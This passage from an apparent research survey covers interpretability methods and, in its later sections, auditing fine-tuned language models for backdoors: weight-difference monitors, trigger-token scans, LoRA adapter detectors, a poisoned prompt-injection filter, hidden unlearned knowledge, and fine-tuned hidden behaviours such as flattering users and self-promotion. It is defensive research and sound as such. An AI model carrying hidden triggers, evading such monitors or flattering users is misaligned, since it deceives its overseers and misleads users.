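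Deleting and restoring components on the capitals task in the 3-billion-parameter model tested the division between early storage and mid-layer routing. Deleting a few of the heads that activation patching ranked highest sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads recovered little of it. Deleting the early neurons that Weight Patching ranked highest reduced performance more, and restoring them recovered much more. No single neuron was responsible, and performance collapsed once enough of them were missing. Restoring neurons found for one kind of instruction mostly recovered performance on that kind.

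Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons supply the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest. On average, 51% of these neurons matched those found by Weight Patching on the capitals task, and 35% did across six tasks. Part of this overlap probably arises because the tracing and the neuron ranking both multiply the same weight changes by gradients of the same signal. There is also reason to doubt the contrast between neurons and heads, because the team copied only the query and output matrices for each head, since some models share key and value matrices among heads. A change stored in a value matrix would not raise any head's score.

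Testing every neuron exactly took about 20 days for the largest model, while a gradient estimate took 28 seconds. The two methods shared 80% of their top 1,000 neurons in the smallest model but only 49% in the largest. The signal was usable for only six kinds of instruction, because the others gave directions too weak to rely on.

### Patching a part and deleting it

Researchers often treat patching a component and deleting its weights as two tests of the same thing. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that they depend on different quantities. In the theorem, each part i adds an amount cᵢ(x) to a score, and the sign of the score decides the answer. Input A has a positive score and input B a negative one. For input B,

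patching part i from A changes the score by cᵢ(A) − cᵢ(B),
deleting part i changes the score by −cᵢ(B).

The effect of patching depends on how much the part's contribution differs between the two inputs, while the effect of deletion depends only on the part's contribution to B. Neither effect limits the size of the other.

The results can differ widely when parts are redundant. Suppose three identical parts each add 3 to the score on input A and −1 on input B, and a constant adds 0.5. Input A then scores 9.5 and input B scores −2.5.

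| Change on input B | Score | Does the answer flip? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch one part from A | −2.5 + 4 = 1.5 | Yes |
| Delete one part | −1.5 | No |
| Delete two parts | −0.5 | No |
| Delete all three | 0.5 | Yes |

Patching makes each part appear to control the answer, while deleting any one part makes none appear to matter. The reverse can also happen. Suppose one part adds −3 on both inputs and another adds 5 on A and 1 on B, so A scores 2 and B scores −2. Patching the constant part changes nothing, but deleting it raises B's score to 1 and flips the answer. None of these parts changes its output when another is deleted, so patching and deletion can disagree without self-repair.

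The disagreement arises because one method replaces a contribution and the other removes it. Editing weights instead of activations makes no difference by itself. Khemais proves that deleting a direction from a component's output weights has exactly the same effect as deleting it from the activations those weights receive. In trained networks, the results of the two deletions differed by less than 0.00001 logits. Deleting weights therefore shows no more about where a function is stored than an equivalent ablation does. Weight Patching can show more because it runs a tuned component on the base model's own activations.

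Khemais also trained small transformers to look up values in a list of keys. A marker in the query showed whether the displayed key was literal or coded. In one network, patching the output of the first MLP layer flipped 85% of answers, but deleting the corresponding directions from its weights left 57% correct. Nearly all the errors came from treating a coded key as literal, so the network could still look up values but had partly lost the ability to decode.

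In another network, deleting one head made the model wrongly decode literal keys in 93% of cases. Deleting the MLP in the same layer as well caused the opposite error, with the model reading coded keys literally 98% of the time. Deleting extra weights as a precaution may therefore replace one error with another. The theorem can't predict this reliably because it assumes that the remaining parts don't respond to the deletion. Over 39 deletions in five networks, its predictions generally got worse as the measured response grew, with a Spearman correlation of −0.83.

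### Splitting weights into parts

All of these interventions need units to copy or delete, and heads and neurons may be the wrong ones. Parameter decomposition learns the units from the weights. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the latest version, called VPD, from Goodfire. It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ,

where part c reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c, and Δ is a small remainder. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, and the directions don't have to be perpendicular, so the method can in principle separate features in superposition.

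For each token, a second network gives every part an importance g_c between 0 and 1. The researchers then run the model with each part multiplied by a number m_c between g_c and 1. A part with an importance of 1 stays intact, while a part with an importance of 0 may be present, absent or anything in between. Training pushes towards four things:

- The model's predictions barely change, whichever values of m_c the researchers pick.
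- Few parts are important on any one token.
- Each part is important on few tokens.
- The remainder Δ is small.

The predictions have to hold under every combination of removals because parts can cancel. If one part adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant parts together would miss their effects. Removing only one changes the logit by 2, so both must count as important in VPD.

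Earlier versions of the method tested this less strictly. The attribution-based version, from early 2025, used gradients to estimate which parts mattered. It stored every part as a full-sized copy of the network's weights, which took too much memory for large models. The stochastic version, later that year, introduced parts that belong to a single matrix and drew the values of m_c at random. VPD also searches for the values that do the most damage.

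Braun and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 parts, and the method used about 10,000 of them. An average of 205 were important at each token position. Allowing up to four times as many parts didn't increase the number used, whereas transcoder features kept splitting into narrower ones.

The original model had a loss of 2.71. With only the important parts switched on, the loss was 2.94, which the original had reached after about 12% of its training. Removing some combinations of the parts marked as unimportant also changed the model's predictions. A search for harmful combinations reached a KL divergence from the original predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160 steps. It may be unrealistic to expect any list to withstand every such search, since a long enough one can exploit noise, but these results show that the list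 of important parts is incomplete.

### What the parts do

Some parts made attention easier to follow. This model uses rotary position embeddings, which had been an obstacle to composition scores. Braun and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the interaction between a query part and a key part separately for each distance between tokens. The only statistic they took from data was the typical sign of each part's activation. One pair interacted strongly at short distances in several heads, which suggested that it makes the model attend to the previous token. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens across those heads. A search limited to the best-known Previous Token Head would have found only some of this effect.

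Another query part was active on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs but usually mattered only after words such as "it" or "there", so its activation alone would have given a misleading picture of its function. The reason is visible in the weights, where the part interacts strongly with two key parts that respond to those words. When neither key part is active, the query part has little to attend to.

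They also looked for the parts of the model that produce one prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the probability of "her" when only the selected parts are sure to remain.

| Parts selected | All other parts removed | Harmful combination of other parts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Some of the six parts carry the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and others respond to the verb "lost". Together they predict "her" better than the whole model does. But they don't suppress the parts that would predict something else, so they fail when some of those parts are restored. The evidence for many published circuits comes from the easier test, in which everything outside the circuit is held at a fixed value.

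Braun and colleagues edited a model by hand so that it would complete emoticons as surprised faces. They changed the write direction of one part that is active at the start of emoticons. The edit worked, but retraining a small add-on to the same matrix with 947 examples gave a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects. They had also chosen the task because a few parts seemed to specialize in it.

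The decomposition depends on the text it is trained on. If it were trained on ordinary inputs to the two-unit network, it would give unit 1 an importance of zero. Unit 1's weights would still be present, because the parts and the remainder have to add up to W. They could end up in the remainder or in parts that seem unused, where an auditor could search for them, but training would give the method no reason to separate them from other unused weights.

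### Linking weights to features

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) rely more on activations. They point out that a matrix can be split in many ways, and that the weights alone don't determine which split corresponds to steps the model uses. Their method, ASPD, pairs each part of a matrix with one feature in the residual stream and switches the part on only when that feature is active. Training requires the features to reproduce the stream and the active parts to reproduce the matrix's output. ASPD therefore gets an error signal at the matrix itself, whereas VPD propagates its signal back from the model's final predictions.

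The team trained both methods on one matrix in each of three models. To test whether each part was readable, they showed a language model four passages that activate the part and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

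On Qwen-3-8B, deleting ASPD parts chosen to affect a particular feature was 6.7 times as selective as deleting random parts. VPD parts did no better than random ones. These results suggest that VPD doesn't yet scale well. However, its developers might have tuned it better, and they designed it to decompose whole models.

Cao and colleagues then split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts and examined the IOI circuit. A part of Duplicate Token Head 3.0 and a part of Induction Head 5.5 were among the strongest inputs to S-Inhibition Head 8.6. Deleting one pair of query and key parts from head 8.6 largely removed its attention to the repeated name. The connection score multiplies the alignment of two parts by how strongly they are active together, so it is zero for parts that are never active at the same time, as with expected residual attribution. The training used no circuit labels,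 but the team knew from earlier work which heads to examine.

ASPD's parts, unlike VPD's, don't have to add up to the matrix. They do have to reproduce the matrix's output on the training text, but if a function is never active on that text, its weights could be missing from the decomposition.

### Training a model with few connections

A developer can also make the original weights easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks while every neuron or channel outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation. These circuits had roughly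 a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same training loss.

One circuit with nine connections determines whether the model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the string.

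Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted two failures from this mechanism. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a simple list twice. A very long nested list should lower the average and make the model close the list only once, since two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.04 over 50. Both failures occurred in the full model. This is unusually good evidence for the circuit, because the predictions held on inputs unlike those the team had used to find it.

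Finding such circuits without task data would be harder. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine, so an analyst might be able to trace them by hand. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubted that anyone could trace them without task data. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. As a partial remedy, they trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark.

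### Circuits that the full model doesn't use

A small, readable circuit can still misrepresent the model it came from. One researcher repeated the experiment with models trained on short English stories and again found smaller circuits in most of the sparse models. But the search also succeeded on a nonsense task, predicting "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for predicting "she" and "he". The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the search must have built the circuit from units that serve other purposes.

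The circuits for real tasks had similar problems. In the full model, one head attended to the name when the model was predicting a pronoun, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the search had kept only value channels that respond to names.

Another test used sentences with two people, in which the final pronoun refers to the first. In every search, the two people had different genders, so a circuit could either match the first person's gender or choose the opposite of the second's. Of the researcher's 100 searches, 77 produced an accurate circuit. Many of these circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. The researcher removed units by setting them to zero, whereas Gao's team set them to average values. Zeroing gave smaller circuits but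 may have made them less faithful. These results give reason to distrust the pruning, but they don't show that the sparse models are hard to understand.

### Testing single weights

If the problem lies in selecting a circuit for one task, one could instead examine each weight across all kinds of text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one MLP weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short Python rule for those places. For instance, zeroing one weight in OpenAI's sparse model changed its predictions at the words "import" and "from".

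Each rule was scored by removing a weight, then restoring it only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.001. If restoring it where the rule applies eliminates 90% of this rise, and restoring it only elsewhere eliminates 10%, the score is min(0.9, 1 − 0.1) = 0.9. To pass, a rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all positions. The strictest test required a weight to pass reliably over ten new samples of text.

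| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The advantage of sparse models grows under stricter testing, so it isn't just a result of fitting rules to one sample. Among the sparse weights with the largest effects on the loss, about a quarter passed reliably. Weights could also be more specific than neurons. One neuron in the Python model responded to numbers in general, but its nine input weights had separate rules, including rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

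A rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so they would miss a weight whose importance depends on meaning or on much earlier text. All the new samples came from the same kind of text as the original, so the test doesn't show whether the rules hold on other kinds.

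## Can the weights of a fine-tuned model reveal a behaviour nobody has triggered?

An auditor who suspects a backdoor has no input that sets it off, so there is nothing to patch or ablate on. But many suspect models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model, and the auditor can subtract one set of weights from the other. For each matrix, the weight difference is

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base.

If both versions of the matrix receive the same activation a, their outputs differ by exactly ΔW · a.

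Suppose fine-tuning added unit 1 to the two-unit network, changing the output weights from (0, 0.5) to (5, 0.5). Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives (5, 0), which isolates unit 1 even though ordinary inputs never activate it. In a language model, the same subtraction removes most of what the model learned in pretraining, such as grammar and general knowledge. But any backdoor would still be mixed with everything else the model learned in fine-tuning, and hard to separate from it.

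### Monitoring the directions that changed

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, apply singular value decomposition to the weight differences of the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the attention-output matrix and the MLP output matrix. They keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values from each difference, which gives 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model.

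A monitor runs alongside the model and computes the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each of these directions. For each direction, it stores the lowest and highest values so far. If the similarity to one direction has stayed between −0.10 and 0.15 on ordinary text, a token with a similarity of 0.40 raises an alarm, and the monitor then widens the range to include that value.

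False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more text. Among n texts from the same source, each is equally likely to have the highest value along a given direction, and equally likely to have the lowest. The latest text therefore sets a new high or low with a probability of about 2/n, and for t directions the probability of any alarm is at most about 2t/n. With 1,280 directions, this limit drops below 1% after 256,000 texts. The true rate should be lower, because one odd text tends to set new highs or lows along several directions at once.

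One of the test models refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present. Zhong and Raghunathan first looked for the trigger in the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. This separated the triggered prompts from the others when the sample contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained 10. The twelfth singular direction of one layer's weight difference separated them cleanly, whether or not the request was harmful. An analysis that kept only the first few singular directions would have missed it.

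Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger. In eight of them, the monitor flagged 93–100% of responses to triggered prompts, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary texts. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%. They attribute this to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and were also common in the ordinary texts. The monitor worked much better in a rerun with other trigger words.

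On five models trained on poisoned human feedback, the monitor caught 99–100% of triggered prompts. A competing method that doesn't use the model's internals caught between 0.3% and 32% at a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the researchers decomposed the tuned weights without first subtracting the base model's weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

Only part of this procedure is static:

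| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Subtract the weights and find the directions | Both sets of weights |
| Set the normal range for each direction | Ordinary text, run through the suspect model |
| Raise an alarm | A prompt that contains the trigger |
| Find out what a direction stands for | Texts that show the behaviour |

The monitor works best if the ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, since otherwise the trigger becomes part of the normal range. But to learn what a direction stands for, an auditor looks at the texts that produced its most extreme values, and those reveal a backdoor only if some of them contain the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge this limit. Their method can catch an attacker's first use of a backdoor after release, which is valuable, but an auditor can't use it to find out beforehand what the backdoor is.

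### Auditing three public models

The same directions can show what an undisclosed fine-tuning process emphasized, provided that ordinary users already bring the behaviour out. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chat transcripts through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarized the ten transcripts with the highest values and the ten with the lowest. The researchers counted keywords in these summaries and then tested some of the suggested habits:

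| | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries that mention emoji | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Responses with emoji, on 50 suitable prompts | 26% | 50% | 6% |
| Summaries that mention steps | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Responses that use the word "first", on 30 maths problems | 30% | 77% | 70% |

The summaries correctly identified Qwen as the heaviest user of emoji, a fact that Zhong and Raghunathan believe nobody had documented. They also led to the unexpected discovery that all three models had directions associated with writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

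The counts are a rough guide, though. OLMo used emoji four times as often as Llama, but only one of its summaries mentioned them, compared with two of Llama's. OLMo's developers publish its training data, so the researchers could check what the method had missed. No summary mentioned politics, which made up 1.7–3.7% of the sampled examples, while three mentioned Midjourney, which made up about 0.1%. A topic's absence from the summaries is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning left it out. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some training data may not change how a model behaves, and recommend testing the behaviour directly.

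### Reading a trigger without running the suspect

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to identify the trigger before anyone has used it. The test models answer questions about capital cities. Users often suggest a wrong answer, and training teaches the models to correct them. But in one of every eight training examples, the question begins with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", and the model learns to agree with the user. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the trained model replies "Lima" without the trigger and "Quito" with it.

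The training data also contains decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which share a word with the trigger but are paired with honest answers. A method that detects only that a prefix is special could therefore return a decoy.

If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a certain token, the matrices that read this token should have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens. Khilar measures this with a salience score for every token k in the vocabulary at layer l:

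σ_l(k) = (1/|M_l|) Σ ‖ΔW · x_l[k]‖.

The sum runs over M_l, a group of matrices that read the residual stream in that layer, either the query, key and value matrices or the input matrices of the MLP. The vector x_l[k] is token k's input to these matrices. If ΔW is diag(2, 0), a token with input (1, 0) scores 2, while one with input (0, 1) scores 0 because fine-tuning did not change the matrix's output for that input. Khilar takes the reference weights from a clean fine-tune of the same base model instead of the base model itself.

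Finding x_l[k] takes some care. At layer 0 it is just the token's embedding, which becomes a worse and worse guide in later layers. Khilar measures the vectors on the base model, which the auditor trusts:

x_l[k] = (1/|C|) Σ_c norm_l(h_l(c ⊕ k)).

Here c is one of five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and c ⊕ k is that opening followed by token k. h_l is the residual stream at the last position, and norm_l is the rescaling that the model applies before the matrix. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the computation takes less than fifteen minutes on one GPU, and the auditor can reuse the results for every later suspect model. The method therefore needs inputs, but they are generic, and the auditor runs them only through the trusted model, never through the suspect.

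### Comparing with clean fine-tunes

Ranking tokens by σ does not work, because many tokens score high in any fine-tune of the same base model. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes σ for every pair among at least five clean fine-tunes, which need not share the suspect's task. These pairs give a normal mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) for each token, and the final score is

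z_l(k) = (σ_l(k) − μ_l(k)) / s_l(k).

With invented numbers for two tokens:

| Token | σ in the suspect | Mean in clean pairs | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " capital" | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| " ledger" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 8 |

The change in the suspect model's weights acts three times as strongly on " capital" as on " ledger", but only the " ledger" score is unusual, because the " capital" score is about the same in clean models.

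The scan covers both groups of matrices in five early layers and takes each token's highest z. It then discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and returns the remaining token with the highest score. The tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", " ledger" and ":". For this backdoor, the scan returned " ledger", which ranked first among 49,152 tokens. An auditor would still have to find the other word, but could test phrases that contain "ledger" instead of guessing blindly.

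Khilar fixed the scoring method before building the final test triggers. The method returned one of the trigger's own tokens in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2 medium. Khilar excludes another six successes out of six in Qwen2.5-0.5B because that model had learned the task poorly. The 14 models use only six different triggers, each with two or three random seeds, so they are less varied than 14 models with separate triggers would be. Even so, the vocabulary is so large that chance could not plausibly explain the result.

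The method needed both refinements to find every trigger. In three cases, the full version found the trigger every time, but the version without the comparison with clean models never did. In a set of twelve models, some with the signal in later layers, the method found the right word in all twelve using the measured vectors, but in only eight using plain embeddings.

The highest z can also be used to detect backdoors in general. At first it flagged two of six clean models, because they were trained with a lower learning rate than the clean models used to set the threshold. Rescaling every weight difference to a typical size removed both false positives, and the method still detected every backdoor in the test.

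### The trace and the mechanism

A backdoor can keep working without the weight changes that reveal its trigger. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The method also ranked a trigger token first in one model that had lost its backdoor altogether. The scan therefore detects a trace of training that can remain even when the backdoor no longer works.

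Other experiments suggest that restoring the weights did so little because the model had several ways to detect the trigger. The backdoor needed roughly the first eight layers as a whole, but no block of four layers was essential. The same kind of redundancy preserves performance on the IOI task when researchers remove the Name Mover Heads.

Even so, deleting the recovered token from the prompt reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5% on average across six models, without lowering accuracy on normal questions. Editing the early layers so they could no longer detect the token reduced the rate to 10%. This edit probably works better than restoring the scanned weights because it blocks every way those layers might detect the token. A further round of training on clean data, a common remedy, left the success rate at 99%.

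These results all come from models with at most about 0.5 billion parameters, on one synthetic task with one kind of misbehaviour. Khilar kept the token embeddings fixed during fine-tuning. The only attempt on a larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, used the raw scores rather than the full method and ranked the trigger between 370th and 666th. The method cannot detect a trigger made only of digits or very short words, because its last step discards such tokens. An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat the method without weakening the backdoor. Khilar did not test any method that searches for triggers by running the suspect model, so it is unclear which approach would find more triggers.

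### Classifying adapters by their weights

Other detectors only label a model as clean or backdoored, without trying to name the trigger. Much of this work concerns LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computation. It leaves the base model unchanged and learns a small update ΔW = BA for each matrix, where B and A are thin matrices. Developers share these updates as separate files called adapters, so anyone who downloads one already has the weight difference.

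*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) classifies adapters by the geometry and spectrum of their updates. Its classifier perfectly separated clean and poisoned adapters on held-out examples for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The paper leaves for future work how the detector handles attackers who adapt to it and test data less like the training data. Such detectors may also need many labelled examples. Khilar reports that one used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

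Lelle (2026) tried a much simpler statistic in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. The adapters turn a Qwen 2.5 model into a filter for prompt injections, which are texts written to hijack an AI system. The backdoor makes the filter label an attack as harmless if the text begins with a reference to a particular internet standard. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to make the backdoor work every time.

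Lelle computes the root mean square of the entries in each of the adapter's 196 update matrices, then uses the standard deviation of these 196 values as the statistic. Its AUC was 1.00 in the smaller model and 0.65 in a model with 7 billion parameters. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Kabra and colleagues used the same measure for toy transformers.

| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters tested | 4 clean, 30 backdoored | 4 clean, 19 backdoored |
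| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Average shift from poisoning | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.53 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the larger model, poisoning changed the statistic less than the random seed did. None of the other 18 statistics that Lelle tried reached 0.70. The adapters with 15 poisoned examples let 96% of triggered attacks through, yet their average on the statistic was the same as that of the clean adapters. Weak backdoors could in principle explain part of the drop, since the adapters with only three poisoned examples let 6% through. The larger model also needed fewer poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor.

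Even the perfect score at 1.5 billion parameters is fragile. The highest value for a clean adapter and the lowest for a backdoored one were only 1% apart, and four clean adapters are too few to show how high clean values can go. The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank, the number of directions that each update can use. The threshold for rank 16 caught none of the backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. In Llama 3.2 1B, with three clean and three backdoored adapters, the same statistic scored 0.56, while four others scored 1.00. A useless statistic has a one-in-twenty chance of ranking all three backdoored adapters highest, so a perfect score is not surprising when 19 statistics are tested.

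Lelle also built a detector that runs the adapter. It adds dozens of unusual prefixes to harmful prompts and checks whether any of them make the filter classify the prompts as harmless. The detector works because a backdoor often responds to more than its exact trigger. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, references to other documents in the same series set off the backdoor 96% of the time, compared with 17% for similar references to other organizations' standards. The detector's thresholds carried over from the smaller Qwen model to the larger one and to Llama without adjustment.

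But the prefixes in the test on the larger Qwen model included references from that same series, a hint that a real auditor might not have. Without such prefixes, the detector missed six backdoored adapters in the smaller model, and the weight statistic caught all six. With a different trigger that wasn't closely related to any of the prefixes, one of the detector's two measures failed completely. The two kinds of evidence complement each other in the small model, but the weight statistic adds nothing in the large one.

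### The matrix that grew most

Lelle's study also directly compares weight changes with causal effects. Each MLP layer in Qwen has two input matrices, called gate and up, and an output matrix called down. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, poisoning increased the average size of the gate updates by 2.9%, more than for any other type of matrix. The down updates grew by 1.9%. An early draft of the paper had concluded that the backdoor worked through the gate matrices.

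Activation patching pointed to a different part of the network. Lelle ran a backdoored adapter on 30 triggered prompts and replaced the outputs of one type of matrix, four layers at a time, with those from a clean adapter.

| Matrix type | Growth from poisoning | Lowest attack success after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 2.9% | 10% |
| Down | 1.9% | 3% |
| Value (attention) | 0.4% | 47% |

The attack succeeded on 73% of these prompts before patching. Weight growth correctly pointed to the MLP layers rather than the value matrices, but it ranked the gate and down matrices in the wrong order. The down matrices' outputs already include the gate matrices' contribution, so a high patching score doesn't prove that the down matrices store the backdoor. The experiment compared only one pair of adapters, and the difference between 3% and 10% is two prompts. The results give good reason to abandon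 the claim about the gate matrices, but they are weak evidence for ranking the down matrices first.

### A government programme's verdict

Lelle's results fit the pattern seen in TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, started in 2019. Teams built detectors and tested them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models, at first mostly image classifiers and later language models as well. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when reference models are available, but that its performance drops sharply on large, complex models, where the statistical signs of a backdoor become too faint.

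Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that makes the model misbehave, has arguably been the most successful approach, especially as models have grown. It requires running the model and takes far more computing power than static weight analysis. Neither approach can conclusively show whether a large language model has a hidden behaviour. The number of possible inputs is enormous, and a trigger may be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Detectors built for one type of model, such as image classifiers, also often failed on another.

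Networks can develop "natural trojans", which are shortcuts learned from ordinary data, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit some of these much like a planted trigger. If the base model used as a reference already has such a shortcut, subtracting its weights will hide the shortcut. If fine-tuning introduced the shortcut by accident, a detector may flag it as a planted backdoor.

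### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

A single statistic for a whole adapter says nothing about what the adapter does. The neuron-by-neuron comparison by Shone and Dunlap gives more specific evidence. They applied it to models in which the hidden behaviour was known:

- backdoors
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations
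- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs never mention it.

The last of these is a useful test for weight analysis, because someone reading the training data would find nothing suspicious. Shone and Dunlap report that the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining. An auditor can therefore use an existing description of a neuron in the base model to interpret a change to it. Such descriptions usually come from the texts that activate the neuron most, so the interpretation depends on previously collected data even though the comparison of weights is static.

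The team also tested neurons as detectors of harmful text, without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no labels to train a classifier with, so neurons may be the only method available.

### Knowledge that unlearning only hid

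Developers can also compare a model with its base model to check whether they have removed knowledge from it. "Unlearning" methods train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, and developers usually judge them by how badly the model then does on a test. Shone and Dunlap examined models meant to forget facts useful for cyberattacks and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

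The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), reports on tests of models after unlearning. Some scored close to 25% on four-option questions, which is what guessing would give. The researchers then ignored the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the answers. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still came first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state returned some of the suppressed answers to first place.

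The methods hid knowledge in two main ways. Some left the model's knowledge in place but suppressed the answer shortly before the output. Others worked much like a backdoor that disrupted the model's computation when triggered by text about cybersecurity. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test were backdoor-like.

Zhong and Raghunathan had reached a similar conclusion from the singular directions of weight differences. Their monitor flagged 91% and 95% of responses on forgotten topics in two unlearned models, but only 36% in a third, which was meant to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They recovered 77% of the third model's original performance on the biology questions and 39% on the cybersecurity ones by steering its activations along the same directions. In both studies the researchers knew which topic to ask about, but an auditor looking for a backdoor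 with an unknown trigger would not know what to ask.

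## Which kind of evidence can an audit of unseen behaviours rely on?

An auditor who doesn't know which trigger or topic to test may want to know whether a model contains something unusual, what that is, which parts of the model carry it, and whether the model is free of it. The auditor can sometimes answer one of these questions with a method that is useless for another. For example, Khilar's scan of weight differences found words from triggers, but it also found a trigger word in a model whose backdoor no longer worked.

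| Question | Reading the weights | Running the model on inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is something unusual present? | Can raise an alarm before anyone has triggered the behaviour, though the alarm may be false | Settles the matter once an input brings the behaviour out |
| What is it? | Sometimes suggests a trigger word or a topic, rarely the behaviour | Shows the behaviour and, with varied inputs, the conditions for it |
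| Which parts carry it? | Shows which parts training changed, if there is a reference model | Shows which parts matter, but only on inputs that trigger the behaviour |
| Is it absent? | Can prove it for small networks with an exact specification, otherwise shows only that known warning signs are missing | Limits how often it can occur, for inputs like those tested |

The question about absence is the hardest, because even millions of random tests reveal little about a trigger that an attacker chose.

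### Fourteen hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared auditing tools mainly on the question of what a hidden behaviour is. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, which differ in how easily an ordinary conversation brings them out:

- Five can appear in almost any conversation: flattering the user, promoting itself, encouraging emotional attachment, becoming more and more peppy, and agreeing with users who are wrong.
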